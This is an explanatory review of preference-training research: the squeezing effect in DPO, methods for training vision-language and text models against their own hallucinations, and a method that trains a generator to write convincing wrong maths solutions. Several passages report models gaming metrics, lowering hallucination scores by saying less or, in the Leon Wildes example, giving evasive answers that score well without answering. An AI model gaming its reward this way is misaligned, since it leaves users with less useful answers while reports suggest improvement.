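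A classifier with 50 classes illustrates the effect. When all classes had a probability of about 0.02, suppressing one spread its probability evenly over the rest. In a second case, the classifier strongly favoured classes 5 to 11. Suppressing class 11, the most probable class, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Suppressing class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and attributes the effect to the softmax, since the experiment involves no language and no deep network.

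To account for the weights that a language model's logits share, Ren and Sutherland break one training step into three factors. If the model trains on a prompt $x_u$ with answer $y_u$, its log-probabilities on another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ determines how this gradient changes the logits on other prompts through the shared weights, and its entries are large when the model processes the two prompts similarly. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts the average change, as in the derivation above. Free logits are the special case in which $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix and the two prompts are the same. In a test with handwritten digits, training on an image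 of a 4 also made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because it processes the two images similarly.

For DPO, the push on each token of the rejected answer is proportional to $\beta(1-a)(1-p)$, where $a$ is the value of the logistic function in the DPO loss and approaches 1 as training separates the pair. Like the log-likelihood loss in the table above, DPO therefore pushes hard on tokens that are already unlikely. It eases off only once the chosen answer is well ahead of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

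Ren and Sutherland tested the theory on small open Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two chat datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random strings of words. Under DPO, the gap between chosen and rejected answers kept widening, as intended. But eventually every kind of response they tracked lost probability, including the chosen answers that DPO was supposed to promote.

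The missing probability can be traced by adding up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), this total rose from −113 to −63, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from −130 to −90. The rise in the total fits the theory, as does the faster decline of the other responses in models that had gone through more fine-tuning before DPO and so had more peaked predictions.

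But Ren (2025) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, that each favourite token is the model's best guess after a stretch of the chosen answer, and that together the tokens need not even be grammatical. They do not form an answer that the model would write. So the rise to −63 is good evidence that the model's predictions became more peaked, but it does not show whether any particular false statement became more common. The datasets consist of chat replies ranked by preference, and nobody checked the favourite tokens for truth.

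### Why pairs do not cancel the effect

The result is more puzzling than it looks, because DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes on the logits add up to

$$(e_{y_w} - p) - (e_{y_l} - p) = e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$$

The terms that raise the favourite answer's probability drop out. Suppose Canberra is the chosen answer and Melbourne the rejected one. For a combined step of size $\eta$, Canberra's log-probability rises by $0.85\eta$, while Sydney's falls by $0.15\eta$ instead of rising. DPO cannot push probability onto Sydney or lower the chosen answer's probability when the logits are free and each answer is a single token.

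Ren argues that this cancellation doesn't happen with real answers because they are sequences. Suppose the chosen reply begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". Once the replies diverge, the model predicts each reply's next token from different preceding text, so the push on one no longer offsets the push on the other. The remaining pushes add up over the rest of the sequence.

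He tested this with a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random training sequences. Training on positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding negative sequences of the same length, with equal weight, made them clearly more peaked. He thinks this happens because each positive example raises the probability of different tokens, while negative examples tend to shift probability to the same few tokens that are already likely. The same reasoning would explain why chosen answers become less likely: each answer's own pair directly raises its probability, but thousands of other pairs slowly lower it.

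### Making the rejected answers likely first

If the harm comes from pushing down unlikely answers, one solution is to make those answers likely before training against them. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the chosen and the rejected answers for two epochs, then ran DPO as usual. They trained a baseline model the same way, but fine-tuned it only on the chosen answers. Two judge models compared the replies to 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often they preferred the model fine-tuned on both sets of answers.

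| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected, but better than the baseline afterwards. The most likely tokens gained less probability than in the baseline, and the other responses declined more slowly. The size of the improvement in the replies is less certain, because the judges differ by up to 14 points and, with about a thousand comparisons, a result of 51.5% could be due to chance. Ren and Sutherland also excluded replies that had degenerated into repetition, a failure they attribute to squeezing. The baseline produced more of these, so the table may understate the benefit.

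The drawback of this remedy for factual errors is that the model has to learn the falsehood first. Ren considers the method generally safe when the rejected answer is only slightly worse than the chosen one, but he warns that DPO may not reliably undo what the model learned from bad answers. He suggests fine-tuning on a variety of valid answers instead, so that the rejected answer is at least in a flatter part of the distribution.

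The Australian example suggests a further limit. Fine-tuning beforehand can protect the correct answer while the leading error still gains more. Suppose fine-tuning on Canberra and Melbourne together brings Sydney to 0.40, Canberra to 0.30 and Melbourne to 0.25, with "I don't know" still at 0.05. $S$ is now 0.315, and a step against Melbourne raises Canberra's log-probability by $0.235\eta$ instead of lowering it, but it raises Sydney's by $0.335\eta$.

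Sampling the rejected answers from the model has a similar effect without teaching it anything false. The average probability of an answer sampled from the model is $\sum_y p_y \cdot p_y$, which is $S$, so the threshold $S - p_y$ is zero on average. Errors from another source may have almost no probability under the model, which puts the threshold near its maximum. This is a strong theoretical reason to prefer on-policy negatives, whether or not they teach the model more about the subject.

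The direct evidence is weaker. Ren and Sutherland did not track on-policy DPO, because its training answers change each round and a fixed set of test responses is hard to follow. They cite other researchers' findings that on-policy versions of DPO often perform better, but suspect reduced squeezing is only part of the reason.

### Easy negatives in a vision-language model

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to models that describe images. In their account, DPO gradually turns most rejected captions into easy negatives, which contribute little to the loss but can still produce large, misdirected updates. DPO's factor $1 - a$ should shrink these updates, but they argue that it does so too slowly. At $a = 0.8$, a fifth of the push remains.

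Their method multiplies the rejected caption's term in the DPO loss by a weight

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected caption, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets the level below which a caption counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how gradual the transition is. A caption that the model already finds very unlikely gets a weight near 0, and a likely one gets a weight near 1. This replaces DPO's indifference to absolute probability with a preference for likely errors.

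Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model with plain DPO and with the weighted version, using 10,000 simple examples from the COCO collection of captioned images, and tested both on 1,000 others. Plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on a single next token, while the weighted version kept it at 50–60%. The expected calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under plain DPO but stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 under the weighted version. The weighted version also scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, compared with 137.2 for plain DPO.

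This is the clearest link between easy negatives and squeezing in a large model, since the main experiments used one with 72 billion parameters. But the weight formula accounted for only part of the improvement in the study's ablations, which remove one component at a time. Replacing the formula with a constant lowered the CIDEr score by 1.1 points, while letting in the extremely easy negatives lowered it by 5.2 and skipping the special fine-tuning stage before DPO lowered it by 5.0. So avoiding the easiest negatives seems to matter more than exactly how training weights the rest.

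The fine-tuning stage is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues write that it keeps the rejected captions from losing too much probability, which would resemble Ren and Sutherland's remedy. But the penalty in Zhang and colleagues' formula applies only when rejected captions become too likely, so it limits their probability instead. The stage's benefit is therefore poor evidence that making the rejected answers likely first helps.

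### Shared weights and long answers

Shared weights can change how the lost probability is divided among the other answers. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of gradients, that any change to one city's logit changes the other cities' logits by 90% as much, while the logit for "I don't know" moves independently. A step that lowers Sydney's logit then lowers Canberra's and Melbourne's too. Canberra's log-probability still rises, but only by $0.037\eta$ instead of $0.415\eta$, and Melbourne's rises by $0.022\eta$. "I don't know" rises by $0.107\eta$, the largest relative gain of the three, and receives 32% rather than 8% of the probability that Sydney loses.

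Under this assumption, abstention has an advantage because it does not resemble the suppressed error. A training step against Melbourne would slightly raise the probability of "I don't know", while Canberra's would still fall. If the model instead represents "I don't know" as similar to a city name, perhaps because both are short, confident replies, the advantage disappears. The softmax formula alone therefore does not determine whether suppressing errors makes the model admit ignorance more often, because that also depends on which answers the model represents as similar.

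Ren and Sutherland's measurements suggest that this similarity depends only partly on meaning. Rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones, as one would want. But when they measured how training on one response affected others, all the responses written by ChatGPT counted as very similar, regardless of topic. A developer who uses ChatGPT to write the false answers might therefore also suppress true answers in the same style. If ChatGPT writes the true answers too, training on them could make the false ones more likely.

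The theory also assumes these similarities stay fairly stable during training, which Ren and Sutherland checked in their experiments. Ren notes that it may fail when training substantially changes the model's internal representations. He also cautions that higher confidence in correct responses does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

When a wrong answer is several tokens long, the loss pushes down all of them, including the harmless ones. Suppose the model's wrong answer is "Surely Sydney", and it gives "Surely" a probability of 0.02 as the opening word and then "Sydney" 0.60. The log-likelihood loss pushes "Surely" down with a force of 0.98 and "Sydney" with only 0.40. Most of the correction goes to an unusual but harmless word, and the probability it frees moves to the model's usual way of starting a sentence. Unlikelihood applied to each token would reverse the emphasis, with forces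 of 0.02 and 0.60. Neither loss takes into account which word is false, so unlikelihood pushes harder on "Sydney" only because the model gives it a higher probability than "Surely".

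## Does rejecting a model's own hallucinations reduce them?

In most published experiments, a model trained against its own hallucinations produces far fewer of them. The reductions are largest for image descriptions and tend to be smaller for biographies and other factual text. Some of these models also say less after training, which lowers the hallucination rate even if they are no more reliable, and only a few studies measure this.

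### From samples to pairs

The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the model and checks their claims, then pairs a supported answer with a hallucinated one and trains the model on the pairs with DPO. Training changes which errors the model makes, so the developer can repeat the process with the new model, although most of the studies below stop after one round.

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, use about the simplest version of this. They sample two descriptions of an image from the model and run an object detector on the image. For each description they compute a score called CHAIR:

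$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{number of mentioned objects}}$$

The description with the lower score becomes the chosen answer and the other becomes the rejected one. Compagnoni and colleagues discarded the nearly 90% of pairs in which the two descriptions tied, which left about 70,000 pairs. They call the method CHAIR-DPO.

Text is harder to check because no detector can list the true facts about a subject. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled ten long answers to each question. They scored the answers with VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into individual claims and compares each with web search results. They then paired the two answers that differed most in precision, the share of claims that the search results support.

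Katherine Tian and colleagues had already built pairs this way for factual text in 2023, using a similar claim checker, in a method now known as FactTune. A 2024 method, Self-Alignment for Factuality, built them without the external checker. According to *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), the model rates the factuality of its own samples, and the ratings determine which answers DPO rejects.

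*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) also relies on the model alone. Its method splits sampled answers into single facts, groups matching facts, and prefers answers whose facts recur across samples. Like semantic entropy, it fails on errors the model repeats. In the Australian example, Sydney would become the chosen answer and Canberra might become the rejected one.

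*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) points out that human annotators often prefer a fluent or confident answer to a correct one, so some datasets reward hallucinations. Its method, F-DPO, swaps the preferred and rejected answers when the rejected one is more correct, and gives extra weight to differences in correctness.

Bad labels have a large effect on the results. Peng and colleagues' method, SENTINEL, checks objects with two detectors. They tested it on the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B using Object HalBench, which measures the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. Training reduced that share from 52.7% to 4.3%. The share after training was 8.3% when they treated objects on which the detectors disagreed as hallucinations, and 10.3% when they treated those objects as real.

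### Which part of the answer to reject

DPO scores an answer as a whole. If the rejected answer consists of the sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, its term in the loss is a sum over all of them:

$$\log \rho(y_l) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

Lowering this sum makes every sentence in the rejected answer less likely, whether it is true or false. Suppose the rejected answer is "Sydney is the capital of Australia. It lies on the Pacific coast. It has a famous opera house." Only the first sentence is false, but the model also learns to avoid the other two. If the chosen answer contains the same true statements, training also makes them more likely, which partly offsets the decrease. Nothing offsets it for true details that appear only in the rejected answer, and any false sentences in the chosen answer become more likely.

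*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solved this by removing the misleading terms from the sum. A separate model marks each sentence as correct or hallucinated, and training then ignores the correct sentences in the rejected answer and the hallucinated sentences in the chosen one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The table shows how the marking model judged all the sentences in Llama's answers.

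| Training | Correct sentences | False sentences | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% |
| DPO on whole answers | 447 | 206 | 68.4% |
| DPO with the mask | 548 | 161 | 77.5% |

Ordinary DPO removed more than half of the false sentences but also a few correct ones. The model wrote roughly a hundred more correct sentences after masked DPO than after ordinary DPO, as expected if rejecting whole answers suppresses true statements. The size of the overall gain is less certain, because the model that judged these sentences had also labelled the training data. On FactScore, a different checker, the share of correct facts rose from 19.4% before training to 25.6% after masked DPO.

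SENTINEL avoids mixed answers by rejecting one sentence at a time. Peng and colleagues noticed that invented objects become more common as a description gets longer, and that removing them from the second sentence made them rarer in later sentences. They therefore intervene at the first hallucination. After pairing the hallucinated sentence with a supported one, they add the supported sentence to the description and continue from there, so the text before every pair contains no hallucinations.

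With the same number of training pairs, 10.1% of descriptions mentioned an object absent from the image after training that rejected whole descriptions, compared with 4.3% after training that rejected single sentences. When the text before the rejected sentence already contained hallucinations, the rate was 14.3%. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference, 12.5% for whole descriptions and 4.0% for sentences, but its sentence method also produces more pairs per image.

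Sentence pairs may also cause less squeezing than whole answers, because they have fewer tokens after the two texts diverge. None of these studies measured squeezing, so this is a guess.

Yoon, Song and Park (2025), in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, reject only the words that are wrong. If the model answers 11:20 for a clock that shows 15:26, only those two times enter the loss. Their method, TL-DPO, adds a second term that trains the model to assign a lower probability to the corrected answer when a mask hides the clock. GPT-4 finds the mistakes and writes the corrections, so only the rejected words come from the model being trained.

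On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image fell from 66.8% to 20.1%. The span loss alone reduced it further, to 14.6%, though the combination did better on most general tests. The narrow target's contribution is hard to judge because the results do not include ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The method also assumes that the two answers are equally good outside the marked words. This seems reasonable when the error is a wrong clock reading, but less so when it is an invented person whom the rest of the paragraph refers to.

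### Whose hallucinations to reject

If a model learns more from likely errors than from unlikely ones, a developer should benefit from finding the hallucinations a particular model is most prone to. Yang and colleagues tested this by editing images. They detected an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and masked it until the detector no longer found it. Then they asked the model for ten descriptions of the edited image. If at least five mentioned the missing object, they counted the image as hallucination-inducing for that model. They then built sentence pairs from these images in the style of SENTINEL.

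A comparison version masked random objects and kept the rest of the method the same. Both versions reduced hallucinations, but the images selected for the model worked better. On Object HalBench, the rate fell from 52.7% to 9.3% with random masks and to 4.0% with selected images. On a new set of edited images that are difficult for several models, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of descriptions before training, 37.2% after training with random masks, and 18.8% after training with selected images. This is fairly direct evidence for preferring likely errors, since the random version also used real hallucinations from the same model.

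The same benchmark shows that a model can describe an object even when it can correctly identify that object as missing. When asked directly whether the object was visible, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes only 3.6% of the time, but it mentioned the object in 47.0% of its descriptions. Training lowered the rate of mentions to 17.4%. In such cases, training seems to help the model use what it can already detect. Hamdan and Yuret similarly thought that tempting answers had kept their model from showing its knowledge of science.

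Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, compared a model's own descriptions with those of other models. Their method, ViPSy, uses an image generator to turn the model's captions into new images. A judge model compares these images with the original image and lists the objects that keep recurring. Using this list as a cue, the model writes eight more descriptions, and the judge picks the best and worst as the training pair. DPO then trains the model to write the better description from the image alone.

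They then kept the cue but had other models write the descriptions. The table shows the average of five hallucination measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where lower is better.

| Source of both descriptions in each pair | Average hallucination score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 |
| The model itself | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |

Training on the other descriptions helped much less, even though stronger models wrote them. The cue mattered less than the source of the descriptions, since training on the model's own descriptions without a cue still lowered the score to 7.1.

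A smaller experiment suggests that the wording is not the main reason. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences of each SENTINEL pair in another style, and the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%. The rewritten sentences presumably kept most of the original mistakes, whereas a different model would make different ones. If so, using the model's own errors matters more than preserving its style.

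But Nam and Jeong replaced the chosen descriptions as well as the rejected ones, so the new chosen descriptions may have caused some of the harm. A result from Gu and colleagues on text makes this plausible. On their 177 questions, training on the model's own pairs raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 77.5%, while pairs sampled from another model, InternLM2-7B, raised it to only 59.4%. When the model still produced the rejected answers but wrote the chosen ones with a reference document at hand, the share fell to 39.4%.

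The answers also became much longer, with 877 correct and 1,347 false sentences. The model had apparently learned to write detailed answers like those in the documents without learning the facts. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training on unfamiliar facts increased hallucinations. These results support sampling both answers from the model, but they do not isolate the benefit of rejecting its own errors. A study would have to keep the chosen answers fixed and change only the source of the rejected ones to do that. The same question applies even more strongly when researchers train separate models to write deceptive rejected answers.

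### Fewer errors or fewer claims?

A model can reduce its hallucination rate by saying less. Suppose each object in a description has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A description with ten objects then has a 40% chance of containing at least one invented object, and one with five objects has a 23% chance. A measure such as Object HalBench would show a large improvement, even though the model is no more reliable. Real models would gain even more from stopping early, because their later sentences contain more hallucinations.

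The next table compares the methods' hallucination rates. For images, the rate is the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the image. For text, it is the average share of claims that are false or unsupported. A dash means the main results don't include this figure.

| Method | Hallucination rate | Correct details | Length or quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | 52.7% → 4.3% | – | Rated detail 8.21 → 8.32 out of 10 |
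| HII-DPO | 52.7% → 4.0% | – | – |
| ViPSy | 51.3% → 4.0% | – | – |
| TL-DPO | 66.8% → 20.1% | – | – |
| CHAIR-DPO | 35.0% → 14.7% | 51.7% → 46.6% of objects in the image | – |
| Mask-DPO, biographies | 69.7% → 60.6% | 16.8 → 12.2 facts | All facts 48.4 → 27.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, DPO | 55.0% → 32.2% | 23.5 → 25.7 claims | Preferred to original in 37.8% of comparisons |
| Chen and colleagues, online training | 55.0% → 31.9% | 23.5 → 29.0 claims | Preferred to original in 54.4% of comparisons |

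The image results come from different benchmarks and test settings, so small differences between methods mean little. None of the main results includes a refusal rate, so a model could look more accurate by declining to answer difficult questions. This would go unnoticed except where a judge also rated how helpful the answers were.

CHAIR-DPO favors caution by design, because it ranks a description with two real objects and no invented ones above a description with ten real objects and one invented one. Compagnoni and colleagues report AMBER's coverage score, the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions. They also varied $\beta$, which controls how far training may move the model. With $\beta = 0.5$, coverage fell from 51.7% to 48.7% and the hallucination rate from 35.0% to 18.4%. With $\beta = 0.2$, both fell further, to the values in the table.

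Lost coverage explains only a small part of this gain. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 7.6% before training to 3.0% after. If that share had stayed at 7.6% and errors were independent, naming a tenth fewer objects would have lowered the share of descriptions with invented objects from 35% to about 32%, well above the observed 14.7%. But the trained model does leave out some correct details. In one example, it stops inventing two people and a chair in a picture of a woman painting a wall, and correctly adds that she wears glasses, but it also stops mentioning a couch that seems to have been there.

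The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In Compagnoni and colleagues' comparison, a method called REVERSE has a hallucination rate of 10.2%, lower than CHAIR-DPO's, but its coverage is only 26.9%, about half that of the untrained model. Another method, MFPO, lowered the rate to 22.5% while coverage rose to 55.7%, so lowering the rate does not have to reduce coverage.

The evidence is weaker for SENTINEL. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's descriptions as slightly more detailed, which suggests there was no large loss of content, but a description can seem detailed because it says a lot about few objects. Peng and colleagues also filtered the untrained model's output, sampling five versions of each sentence and keeping one in which a detector found no invented object. This lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only to 33.5%, while training with labels from the same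 detector lowered it to 14.3%. The gap gives some reason for suspicion, because the trained model may name fewer objects, though it may instead have learned to judge images better than the filter does. A coverage score would help to distinguish these explanations.

Yang and colleagues observed the problem in a variant of their own method. This variant pairs one true description with two images, the original and a copy with an object masked, and trains the model to assign the description a lower probability when given the masked copy. Adding such pairs to SENTINEL's data lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 1.5%. But most of the description is still true of the masked copy, so training also penalizes correct details. Yang and colleagues say the model tends to become briefer and less likely to describe details. Its accuracy on general questions about images also dropped slightly.

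Mask-DPO cut the number of false facts in the model's biographies by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, and the number of correct facts by more than a quarter. Random cuts would have reduced both by the same proportion, so the training removed false facts selectively. But Gu and colleagues also tested FactTune, the 2023 method, which reached 38.0% factual accuracy with 15.9 correct facts per answer, compared with 39.4% and 12.2 for Mask-DPO. A user who wants an informative biography might reasonably prefer FactTune.

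Chen and colleagues control for length most directly. They kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 10%, because more factual answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn from DPO to write short answers. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, with no such limit on length. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. DPO on the length-matched pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7 per answer, so saying less cannot explain the second gain in precision.

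The answers became worse in another way, however. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred them to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues found a likely reason when they switched to GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on precision and the number of supported claims but hardly answers the question.

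They tested several rewards to prevent this.

| What the reward measures | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison with the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

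The model with the highest precision and the most supported claims also wrote the answers that the judge rated lowest. Counting correct details can therefore reveal that answers have become less detailed, but it doesn't ensure that the details are relevant. The last version is the best evidence in this group that training can halve false claims without making answers shorter or less useful. Most of the improvement in quality came from the extra term in the reward, since GRPO with precision alone did only somewhat better than DPO with the judge. Automatic checkers and judges produced all these figures, and no human verified the claims.

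### Hallucinations of other kinds

SENTINEL's training pairs concern only whether an object is present. Peng and colleagues used AMBER's yes-or-no questions about images to test whether the training helps with other mistakes. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Subject of the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 82.4 | 88.7 |
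| Number | 69.9 | 74.8 |
| Attributes | 64.0 | 67.6 |
| State | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Relations between objects | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| Actions | 81.1 | 82.1 |

Scores rose for all six kinds, and most for the kind in the training data. The model only answers yes or no, so shorter descriptions can't explain the gains, but a greater tendency to answer no might contribute.

The benefit is much smaller on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and questions that require reasoning about an image. SENTINEL raised accuracy there from 46.9% to 47.6%, and ViPSy from 46.8% to 48.1%. Two earlier methods in the comparison, RLAIF-V and TPO, reduced invented objects but made models worse at other visual judgements. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell to 7.8% with RLAIF-V and 5.6% with TPO, while accuracy on HallusionBench dropped to 35.4% and 40.1%.

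In text, Gu and colleagues found that the gains carried over to topics outside the training set, and that adding topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. Training worked best on the topics closest to the test topics in the model's own grouping, which suggests that the benefit spreads mainly to related subjects.

It is also unclear how well these methods work on newer models. Most of the image results come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinates a lot. Nam and Jeong lowered its average hallucination score by 85%, but the same method lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by only 14%, from 9.5 to 8.2. Yang and colleagues did better with that model, reducing its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 15.0% to 2.8%. When Yoon and colleagues applied TL-DPO to a Llama 3 model that mentioned absent objects in only 5.5% of descriptions, the rate rose to 7.1%.

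## Can convincing wrong answers be made to order?

When a developer samples errors from a model, many are careless or badly formatted. Several groups have tried to get more convincing ones, either by training a model to write them or by picking near misses from a large pool. The gains in accuracy so far are small. One risk is that a supposed error is more likely to be correct if it is convincing. Another is that a model can learn to recognize who wrote an answer without learning to judge whether it is true.

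### A model trained to be convincingly wrong

Di and colleagues call their method Plausible Negative Samples, or PNS. It starts with a reward model. They sampled several solutions to each of a large set of maths problems, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give any solution a single score $r(y)$. The loss for a correct solution $y_w$ and a wrong one $y_l$ is

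$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(y_w) + r(y_l)\big)^2$$

The first term pushes the correct solution's score above the wrong one's, and the second keeps the scores centred on zero. On pairs of solutions from MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, the reward model picked the correct one 81% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 73% of the time, and Qwen3 without this training did no better than chance.

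They then used GRPO to train a second model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to write wrong solutions that score highly. Its reward reverses the usual one:

$$r_{\text{PNS}} = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{well formed and wrong} \\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{well formed and correct} \\ -1 & \text{badly formed} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is another language model's rating of the reasoning, on the same scale. A solution counts as well formed only if it gives a final answer in the expected place and shows actual calculations. Without that condition, the generator could get the reward for being wrong by garbling its answer.

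For example, a convincing wrong solution with $r_{\text{rm}} = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{cot}} = 0.8$ gets a reward of 1.85. A clumsy wrong solution with 0.1 and 0.4 gets 1.25, and a correct solution with $r_{\text{cot}} = 0.8$ gets only 0.40. So at first the generator mostly learns to be wrong. But GRPO compares solutions within a group, so once all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, only the differences in quality still matter, and training favours the most convincing errors.

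After 200 training steps, the generator's wrong solutions scored almost like correct ones. Di and colleagues measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of scores would have to shift to match another. The distance to correct solutions was 1.12 for the generated errors and 3.70 for ordinary sampled errors. The generated solutions also tended to misstate a theorem, definition or fact inside an otherwise coherent argument, while the sampled errors mostly involved faulty logic.

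These look like near misses. However, Di and colleagues measured the result with the same reward model they had trained the generator against, so the generator may partly have learned quirks that raise that model's score. They did not test whether people find the errors hard to spot.

### Small gains over reinforcement learning

Di and colleagues used these errors to build DPO pairs in which the chosen answer is the target model's own correct solution and the rejected answer comes from the generator. They trained three target models on these pairs, and all three models had already been through reinforcement learning on maths. The table shows the averages they report over seven benchmarks (five maths tests and the science tests ARC and GPQA) for this method and three other ways of using wrong solutions after reinforcement learning.

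| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| RL, then DPO against sampled errors | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO against errors from a generator trained on a language model's ratings | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
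| RL, then DPO against PNS errors | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

PNS was the only method that improved on reinforcement learning for all three models, but only by 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, which matches neither these differences nor the relative gains of 1.2%, 1.7% and 1.0%. It does equal the gap between 39.89 and 37.86, so it may be the advantage over fine-tuning on wrong solutions. The averages also look wrong, because each equals the sum of the seven scores divided by eight. Dividing by seven raises the improvements to 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 and doesn't change the ranking.

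Scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. On Qwen2.5-7B, PNS raised the ARC score from 85.67 to 90.44 and the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 11.00 to 14.67. The GPQA score fell from 39.90 to 36.36, and scores on two of the five maths tests fell by one to two points. Without ARC, the average would have dropped. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about one more problem solved, and the loss on GPQA is seven questions out of 198. Repeating the training could easily produce changes of this size, and Di and colleagues give no results from repeated runs.

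Training against ordinary sampled errors left all three models performing worse than no further training did. Di and colleagues conclude that such errors are often too easy to tell from correct solutions. I expect a more mundane cause in at least one case.

On Llama, the whole shortfall came from GPQA, where the score dropped from 30.81 to 21.21. Guessing would get about 25% on these four-option questions, so the model may have stopped giving its answers in the expected format. With GPQA left out, the sampled errors gave Llama the best average of any method, including PNS. This weakens the case that training on convincing errors helps more than training on ordinary ones.

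### Convincing to a judge, but perhaps unlikely for the model

A reward model rates PNS errors as plausible, but the method doesn't measure how probable they are under the model that later trains against them. One generator supplied the errors for all three target models, including Llama, which comes from a different developer. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same starting point as the generator, had since been trained to answer correctly, while the generator was trained to answer incorrectly.

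In the Australian example, such a generator might write a persuasive case for Melbourne. A model that trains against it learns to avoid an argument it would rarely have made, but this doesn't correct its real weakness, which is answering Sydney. The squeezing effect could even make that answer more likely.

One could easily check how much this matters by computing the log-probability of the generated errors under each target model, but Di and colleagues do not report this check. The improvement was smallest on Llama, as one would expect if models learn less from unlikely errors, but the differences between the three models are too small to support any conclusion.

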